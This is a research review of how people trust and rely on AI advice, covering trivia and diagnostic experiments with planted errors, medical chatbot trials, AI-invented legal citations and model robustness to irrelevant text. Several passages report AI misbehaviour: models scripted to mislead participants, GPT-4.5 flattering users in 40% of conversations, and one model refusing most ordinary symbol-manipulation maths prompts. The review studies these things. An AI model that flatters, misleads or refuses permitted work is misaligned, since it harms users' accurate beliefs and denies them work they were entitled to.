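| No AI, stakes | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| AI, stakes | 16 | 76 | 8 |

Financial stakes made people with AI a little more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer more often, and got more right. Even so, under the payment rule, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without AI and nothing for someone who left every question blank.

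Contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted, AI didn't weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline to answer in any of the three experiments. Whether people asked for the advice also made little difference. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, and when there were no stakes, participants declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

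Across the experiments without stakes, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. AI raised the average rating from 37.7 to 73.5 with stakes and from 29.6 to 75.9 without them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But that is true only in hindsight, since participants couldn't have known that the researchers had chosen the questions to defeat the model. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI put their chance well above that, so they were right to answer given their confidence. Their mistake was to assume that a chatbot would know about films, which is usually reasonable.

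People with the AI gave 11 right answers per 100, compared with 28 in the group without it. If they had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given as many right answers as the other group, plus some extra wrong ones. So about 17 times in 100, someone who could have answered correctly gave a wrong answer instead. They may not have overruled their own memory, since a person who opens the chatbot first might never try to remember.

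### Doctors who received planted errors

Most people know little about film trivia and lose little by being wrong about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

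In the summer of 2025, physicians in an experiment each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

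Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those three fell by about 28 points.

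The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. It compares physicians who got good advice with physicians who got partly bad advice, so it includes any benefit from the good advice. In the first puzzle experiment, the difference between a right chatbot and a wrong one was 39.5 points, and nearly two thirds of that came from the right one's help. The same could be true of the physicians. If so, those who saw planted errors did only slightly worse than they would have done alone.

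The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more. The group that ran the trial later tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

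### Whether it matters that the advice came from an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in their reply to the trial, that wrong information from any source makes doctors' diagnoses less accurate. A mistaken note from a colleague would probably also have this effect. If the loss of accuracy would be the same, the trial is evidence about bad information rather than automation.

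To test whether the AI label lowers scores, a trial would need a control group that saw the same errors in the same words, but attributed to a senior colleague or a reference book. If that group's scores fell just as far, the AI label would not explain the drop. Comparing both with a group given no advice would show how much the errors lowered scores.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, made the main part of this comparison using chest X-rays, before chatbots were in general use. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight cases each, with accurate advice on six and inaccurate advice on two. Human experts had determined all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

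Inaccurate advice lowered diagnostic accuracy in both groups of physicians. When the advice was inaccurate, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both cases wrong. Labelling advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy, although the radiologists rated advice as worse when it carried that label. A survey of their attitudes alone would therefore have overstated how sceptically they treated AI advice when diagnosing.

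This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on the label. But Gaube and colleagues kept the advice identical, so we can't tell from their study whether a chatbot's errors are more persuasive than the errors doctors already meet. A chatbot writes fluent reasons for whatever it recommends, and a doctor can consult it on every case, which is more often than most colleagues would accept. Even if wrong advice does the same harm from any source, people may take in more of it from a source that is always available.

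Sánchez describes two breast-screening experiments that help show how much expertise protects people. Both used image-reading systems, real or simulated, not language models. In one, radiologists saw suggested ratings for mammograms, and 12 of the 40 suggestions that counted were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the other experiment, ten screening readers had a median detection rate of 71% for cancers the AI had failed to mark when they worked alone, and 39% when they worked with the AI. Because it includes unaided work, this comparison is better evidence of harm than the first experiment, although the sample is very small. It also shows that people can follow an AI when it marks nothing, as well as when it makes a suggestion.

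### How right answers get lost in conversation

People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a right answer that is available to them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. They had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

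Given the full description of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better than the users of any of the three models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the information went missing.

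| Share naming a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information that the model needed. Participants added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

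The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half as many participants put one in their final answer. The good advice came mixed with bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the list that doctors had drawn up for the case. Of the conditions participants reported, 38.7% were on the list, so people choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have done almost as well. As in the experiments with planted errors, participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, and here they discarded right ones as a result.

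The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants with a model and the control group both chose the right course of action around 43% of the time. The models alone were correct only 56.3% of the time, so participants using them had less accuracy to lose on this task.

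These participants weren't ill or frightened, and real patients might describe their own symptoms more fully than someone working from a script. The models are also two years old. A newer model that asked better questions could get much of the information that participants left out, but it's less clear whether it would also help people pick the right condition from its suggestions. Ordinary tests of models are little help in predicting this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

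Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure either.

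### Evidence from courts and clinics

People submit false AI-generated citations to courts even when they have a strong reason to check them. A lawyer who cites a non-existent case risks a public reprimand from a judge, and looking up a citation is usually quick. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of legal decisions about material that generative AI invented, typically false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025 and reported that courts had written about 90% of them that year. The count had reached 1,545 by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), so the database grew by an average of more than five entries a day between those dates.

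The count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, or how many of those contained correct citations. The database also leaves out fabrications that no court noticed, and includes a few cases of alleged but unconfirmed AI use. The growth could come from wider use of chatbots, more suspicious judges or more careless filers, and some new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. The cases do show that some filers don't check citations even when checking is easy and errors can have professional consequences.

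Records of behavior are more informative on this point than self-reports, and they show that people vary widely. When Yazan and colleagues logged browsing during a quiz, 82 of 199 participants opened ordinary websites for every question and 63 opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a link. Participants in both experiments knew they were there to answer questions well. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe presumably checks less, which may be reasonable.

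One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot called PreA, whose output some specialists received when they saw a patient. If they had copied it wholesale, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. But a classifier trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. They regard this as compelling evidence against direct adoption. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway. The trial also doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

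### From planted errors to rarer ones

The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong half the time, and the one in the film experiments was nearly always wrong. Current models make fewer errors on questions like these, so the results can't be applied to ordinary use without some adjustment.

The film questions are the clearest case. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to newer models. None identified the car that one character drives, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got the other five right by the study's list of acceptable answers. A participant who copied either of them would have scored 83%, about three times what people managed alone, whereas the same behaviour with an earlier model cut accuracy to a third. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually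 right. If they do, it would mostly be an improvement.

On the puzzles, a right answer from the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14, so access to the chatbot would raise accuracy overall if it were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people used it as they did in the experiment, they would get about 69% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% alone. Its wrong answers would lower their score by less than one point. They would lose far more by leaving it unopened on nearly half of the puzzles, since copying its answer every time would score 95%. As models improve on a given kind of question, underreliance becomes the more harmful mistake on average, although a single wrong answer about a medicine can matter more than many right answers about puzzles.

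People would probably open a reliable chatbot more often than this calculation assumes. They might also stop looking for errors and so follow a larger share of the remaining wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers that people already find tempting, whereas a strong model's remaining mistakes may be ones that few people would make or recognise. The best evidence on natural errors comes from Spitzer and colleagues, who showed radiologists GPT-4's own mistaken diagnoses. In most formats, the radiologists followed these much less often than people followed the planted errors in the puzzle experiment, but they were specialists working in their own field.

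The findings on payment and feedback are the least likely to apply elsewhere. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so participants who learned the outcome of every answer could discover within a few puzzles that it was unreliable. If it were wrong once in twenty answers, about 70% of people answering seven puzzles would never see it make a mistake. They would need much longer experience to learn when to doubt it, and that experience might instead teach them not to doubt it.

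## Whether experience teaches people when to trust a model

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could learn from experience how far to believe it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Each participant discussed five questions with the same adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they came to rely on a good adviser more than on a bad one. Without that feedback, they showed no significant sign of learning.

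### Five conversations with one adviser

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Each question had two options, and the students got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

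Participants then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, which tested what participants had learned, the model always argued against the participant's original answer, which was right for about half of them. Jones and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they ended up choosing the model's answer.

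The fifth question was one the participant had been especially unsure about, so some people might have switched without any persuasion. The researchers estimated the chance of this as

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

where $c$ is the participant's initial confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Someone who was guessing would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a chance baseline of about 40%. This is an assumption and not a measurement, because no group reconsidered the question without an adviser.

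The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students and no feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Its last question was one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so the model had the much harder task of talking people out of a right answer they firmly believed. The table shows how often the model succeeded on the last question.

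| | Model always right before | Half right | Always wrong | Chance baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% | about 40% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 40% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% | about 3% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% | about 3% |

(Experiment 3 figures are for participants who had conversations. It had no half-right group.)

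Participants in Experiment 1 learned something from feedback, but less than they could have. With two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the other option. After four errors in a row, 61% still accepted the fifth suggestion, though anyone who expected the errors to continue should have rejected it. Without feedback, the always-wrong model did as well as the always-right one in Experiment 2. Its 10-point lead in Experiment 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

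Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. This fits the first two experiments, where persuasion was near 90% without feedback and had little room to rise. It fits the third less well, because feedback cut the always-wrong model's success from 48% to 21% but also raised the always-right model's success from 38% to 67%. With roughly 50 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain either change. Two thirds of the people who had seen the model proved right four times gave up a right answer when it then argued for a wrong one. They had correctly learned that the model was reliable, which made them more likely to be misled by its first error.

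Some participants in the third experiment got only a one-line message giving the model's answer without reasons. These messages persuaded far fewer people than conversations did (17% compared with 42% overall), but feedback again led people to distinguish a good record from a bad one. People may simply be learning how reliable the advice is, whether or not they have built rapport with the adviser.

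### Prior confidence and the adviser's motives

Conversation did help people resist false claims when they were already confident. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments, where the truth of the model's claim did not depend on its track record. Among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. Among those who were 90% confident, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive.

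This protection is limited because people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Confidence can also be misplaced. On these deliberately tricky questions, participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. People who reported enjoying effortful thinking resisted persuasion slightly better, but people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did not.

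People did not seem to trust the model less after rejecting its false arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the model persuaded 81% of participants who disagreed with it when its claim was true and 48% when it was false. About half of the false arguments failed, but the model that had made them was no less persuasive on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

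Participants also could not tell whether a bad adviser was mistaken or working against them. In the first experiment, they rated both explanations for its false statements on a seven-point scale. For the always-wrong model, they rated honest error 5.7 and an instruction to mislead 5.9. The model had in fact been instructed to mislead, and participants had two clues. The consent form had warned that the study involved some deception, and an adviser that was guessing would get all four two-option questions wrong only one time in 16. The distinction matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may still be useful on other subjects, which may not be true of one instructed to mislead.

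### Language models and human advisers

The fourth experiment, with American adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

A good record made GPT-5 more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

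These human advisers were not experts. They had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, and in 48% of conversations this was not the answer they had originally given. When defending a true claim, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The result shows that GPT-5 argues better than a stranger who may not know the subject, but not whether people would trust it over a physics teacher.

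The study also does not test the effect of labeling the advisor as an AI, because participants heard only that they would talk to "an advisor". Still, 94% of those talking to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI, while those talking to a person guessed no better than chance.

### How trust falls and recovers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that followed people for longer and measured how they reacted when a good system went wrong. Each participant saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, which showed a confidence percentage with each one. For each answer, they decided whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then saw the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

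One group saw confidence percentages that were informative throughout. Another saw percentages that were informative except on answers 11 to 15, which were all wrong despite confidence of 70% to 100%. The first group bet an average of 7 cents, and the second bet 5 cents. Right answers with very low confidence damaged trust less than confident errors did.

In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, people's judgement recovered better than their willingness to bet. Participants who saw nine such errors judged 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% after it. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who had seen no confident errors bet 6.8 cents by then. Participants had relearned how to use the percentages but still bet as if the percentages were less useful.

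Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other kind. This is sensible if errors in one subject predict errors in another, but a language model's errors may not.

People can also react too little to errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants who saw one, three or five errors in ten attempts bid an average of 27, 24 and 21 cents to use the tool for a chance at 50 cents. If they had expected the same success rates to continue and cared only about average earnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, their bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's apparent value fell by 20. Participants may have bid less than these amounts partly because they had to write their own instructions for the tool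 and doubted their ability to do it well.

Trust can rise without any evidence of accuracy. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model, and their trust ratings rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Their belief in their own ability fell by about the same amount. These results concern attitudes, so they don't contradict the finding by Jones and colleagues that behaviour stayed flat without feedback.

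How people learn of a chatbot's error also affects how much they trust it afterwards. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, an "expert" bot or Drew itself later corrected the claim. The three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after the expert bot's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

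Sen and Lee found that people trusted Drew more when it corrected its own error than when the correction came from outside. They describe self-correction as repairing trust, but they measured trust only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no error, so they could not show that it restored lost trust. The extra trust may be reasonable if a chatbot regularly catches its own mistakes. But Drew did so because the researchers had scripted it, and people who gave it credit could easily have overestimated how often it would happen again.

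### What users report about errors they have met

Surveys cover longer experience than these experiments, but they depend on which errors people noticed. In the survey Ryser and colleagues ran in December 2024 and January 2025, 68% of chatbot users said they had encountered hallucinations and 18% said they had not. Twenty percent said their trust had fallen slightly, 31% said it had fallen a lot, and the rest reported no change.

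Some of that loss came from the survey itself. Two participants appear to have lost trust when they read its example of a hallucination, and one wrote that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure. Both had presumably used chatbots without learning that chatbots make this kind of error.

According to Ryser and colleagues, people sensibly trust answers less and check them more when more is at stake. A quarter of participants described checking in this way. It is a good way to limit harm, but higher stakes don't make an error more likely, so a person can check every answer that matters to her and still not know which subjects the model gets wrong. Others checked only when an answer seemed strange, so they would miss plausible errors.

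People's reports of whether they check answers are hard to interpret. In this survey, 38% said they always verified answers and 11% said they never did. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, nearly all frequent chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. There was no detectable link between their trust and their checking (a correlation of 0.01).

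Pyae takes this as evidence that checking can be a habit that does not depend on distrust. In the browsing logs collected by Yazan and colleagues, however, people who reported more trust opened fewer websites. Pyae used one question for trust and one for checking, and neither recorded what people did, so trust and actual checking could still be moderately linked.

### Whether habit weakens judgement

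Long use might make people worse at spotting errors. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, examined this in two randomised experiments, with 338 students and 563 online workers. Each participant saw a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to a GPT-4o version that either kept the medical content or contained deliberate errors, in three places for the students and six for the workers. Participants then rated their trust in the generated version on a five-point scale. A questionnaire had also measured their "learned dependency", or habitual reliance on AI to solve problems.

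On average, people trusted correct versions more than incorrect ones, but this gap was smaller among people who reported more dependency. For each extra point of dependency, the gap was 0.40 points smaller among students and 0.46 points smaller among workers. The gap was only 0.20 points for a worker of average dependency, so on this estimate it would disappear at about 0.44 points above the average. Printing the key passages in bold had no significant effect.

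The researchers randomised the errors and the bold type, but not how dependent participants were on AI, so their results cannot show that using AI weakened anyone's judgement. People who trust readily may become dependent as a result. Some participants may also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and they would report high dependency and high trust in both versions, which would produce the same pattern. The workers' results hint at this. The fitted line implies that the most dependent workers trusted incorrect versions more than correct ones, which careless answering explains more easily than habit does.

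### Why ordinary use gives poor feedback

Experiments that show people the right answer within seconds are unlike most uses of a chatbot. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to notice mistakes. The results of advice about money, diet or careers may take years to appear, and other causes affect them too. A rejected job application, for example, is weak evidence that the chatbot gave bad advice on the cover letter. Many questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a definite answer.

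People might still learn from how often a model agrees with them. Suppose a person is right on a share $a$ of two-option questions, the model is right on a share $b$, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on a share

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the questions. If she is right 80% of the time, she will agree with a 95% accurate model on 77% of questions and with a model that guesses on 50%. The difference tells her something about the model. But if she is only guessing herself, she will agree with any model half the time, however good or bad it is. This kind of learning works on subjects she already knows and fails on those where she most needs help.

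Jones and colleagues cite older studies in which people did learn the quality of human advisers without feedback, partly by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. Their own experiments removed this clue by making the model agree with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions, so the results may underestimate what a knowledgeable user could learn. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with short recommendations from an opaque algorithm, also gave no explicit feedback and found no overall learning.

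### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a user who checks answers perfectly will learn little if errors are rare. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and she checks 20 of its answers, chosen at random. The chance that she finds no errors is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracy levels, with the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

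| Model's accuracy | Chance of finding no error in 20 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 97% | 54% | 99 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty right answers in a row rule out a very bad model, but they don't distinguish well between a model that is wrong once in 100 answers and one that is wrong once in 20, although the second makes five times as many mistakes.

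She also learns nothing from her 20 checks about where the errors lie. If a tenth of her questions are about tax, and the model is wrong on 21% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 97%. Her 20 checks would include about two tax questions, and there is a 62% chance that both answers would be right. If one were wrong, she would still have to work out whether the problem was tax, arithmetic or her phrasing of the question. She would need many checks on each subject, and a reason to divide the subjects the right way, to learn where a model fails.

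Imperfect checking makes this worse. If a user recognises only a third of the errors in the answers she checks, a model that is 97% accurate will look 99% accurate to her, and she will have an 82% chance of finding no errors in 20 checks.

By the time a user has checked enough answers to know when to trust a model, the model may have changed. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model. Under similar instructions, GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and never gave up its assigned position. A user's experience of one model's mistakes may be a poor guide to its replacement, even when the chatbot keeps the same name.

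## Inputs that make a model answer wrongly

Small changes to a model's input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A user who knows how often a model is right on her usual questions may therefore still be surprised when she rewords one. Some of these changes are accidental, such as different wording or irrelevant text. Others are made by an attacker, who may have tried thousands of inputs to find one that makes the model answer wrongly.

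### Asking an easy question again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote three close variants of each of the 136 questions, changing names, layout or other details but testing the same skill. Each model answered all 544 versions six times.

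The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers to one set of four versions, four to each, are all right. If a model answers version $j$ correctly $c_j$ times out of six, its score for the set is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A single mistake in the 24 answers cuts this to 5/15, or 33%.

| Model | Right on one try | Right four times on the same version | Right 16 times across four versions |
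| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The 86% average therefore means that mistakes cluster on particular versions. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when one right answer in four tries was enough, so it got nearly every version either always right or always wrong. Asking it again would hardly ever correct a wrong answer.

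These figures are not everyday error rates, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Individuals working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, below the best models' score for a single try.

People and models tend to make mistakes on different tasks. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks where the models were least accurate. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems they do. A user with this expectation will double-check a model's logical deductions but accept its object counts, which are more likely to be wrong.

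A wrong count also looks much like a right one. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or wrong in a single element. When a model labelled the wrong answers, it marked 39% of those from Anthropic's models as expressing doubt or offering alternatives, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. With a second model as the labeller, the rates were 26%, 10% and 6%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in right answers, so these rates don't show whether a hedge is a useful warning.

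Asking a different company's model may be a weaker check on an answer than it seems. When any of the 12 best models failed on a set of versions of a question, the failures were usually limited to one version, and different models often failed on the same one. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined.

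Some failures are visible to the user, such as refusals, which waste time but don't leave the user believing something false. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the presentation of maths problems in 13 ways, including running the text vertically. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols.

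### Irrelevant text

People often ask a question in the middle of a long conversation or paste it in with a document. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested how surrounding text affects a model's answers by putting about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four standard tests. They sampled 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without it.

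Average accuracy hardly moved. For GPT-5.5, it changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four tests. But an average can hide large changes in both directions, so the researchers also measured the size of the change on each question. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, the instability over $N$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If half the questions gain 10 points and half lose 10, the average change is zero and the instability is 10 points. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The last two columns subtract an estimate of the change that random sampling alone would produce.

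| Model | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

These models answered without reasoning first. A little reasoning sharply reduced the problem for GPT-5.4, although answers to some questions still got much worse. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that long irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning.

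It is hard to predict which questions a model will answer less accurately when random padding is added. The changes were uncorrelated between models, unlike the shared failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, probably because an awkward question causes trouble for every model, whereas random padding affects each one differently. A model's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not in which direction. More realistic surroundings had similar effects. For GPT-5.4, a history of 20 unrelated questions and answers caused more instability than the made-up words did. A user deep in a long chat might therefore get a different answer than she would in a new one, without any sign of this on her screen.

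Text that looks relevant does more harm on average. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage that seemed relevant but wasn't needed. The passage, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 points from 58.7%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

With the passage, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%. Models still gave an explanation when asked about as often (92% of the time, compared with 93% without the passage), and their final answers followed from the stated reasoning about as often (85%, compared with 86%). A reader who judges an explanation by whether it is complete and consistent would have no warning that the reasoning was wrong more often.

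Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, because models that reason by default lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be chance. That conclusion is fair when the loss is measured in percentage points, but as a share of the answers they would otherwise have got right, the reasoning models lost about 17% and the others about 31%. The title's claim about confidence has weaker support. The models rated problems with the passage as 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, which could also be chance (p = 0.07), and a difficulty rating is not the same as confidence in an answer.

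Other experiments suggest that a short passage can do more damage than thousands of nonsense words because it is relevant to the question. In *QMFOL* (2026), 600 tokens of unimportant filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on logic problems only from 76.7% to 75.7%, and most of the damage came from extra rules that resembled the useful ones. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the number of distracting items fixed and made them more like the target. Accuracy fell in maths and especially in analogies, where the distractors suggested a rival rule, but not on questions that named the people or things to follow.

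Irrelevant details may mislead models because problems in textbooks and tests rarely include facts the solver doesn't need. A model trained on such problems may learn to use whatever it is given. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models often worked irrelevant details of an image into their reasoning and treated them as evidence. Reasoning models mentioned such details more often than the models they were built from.

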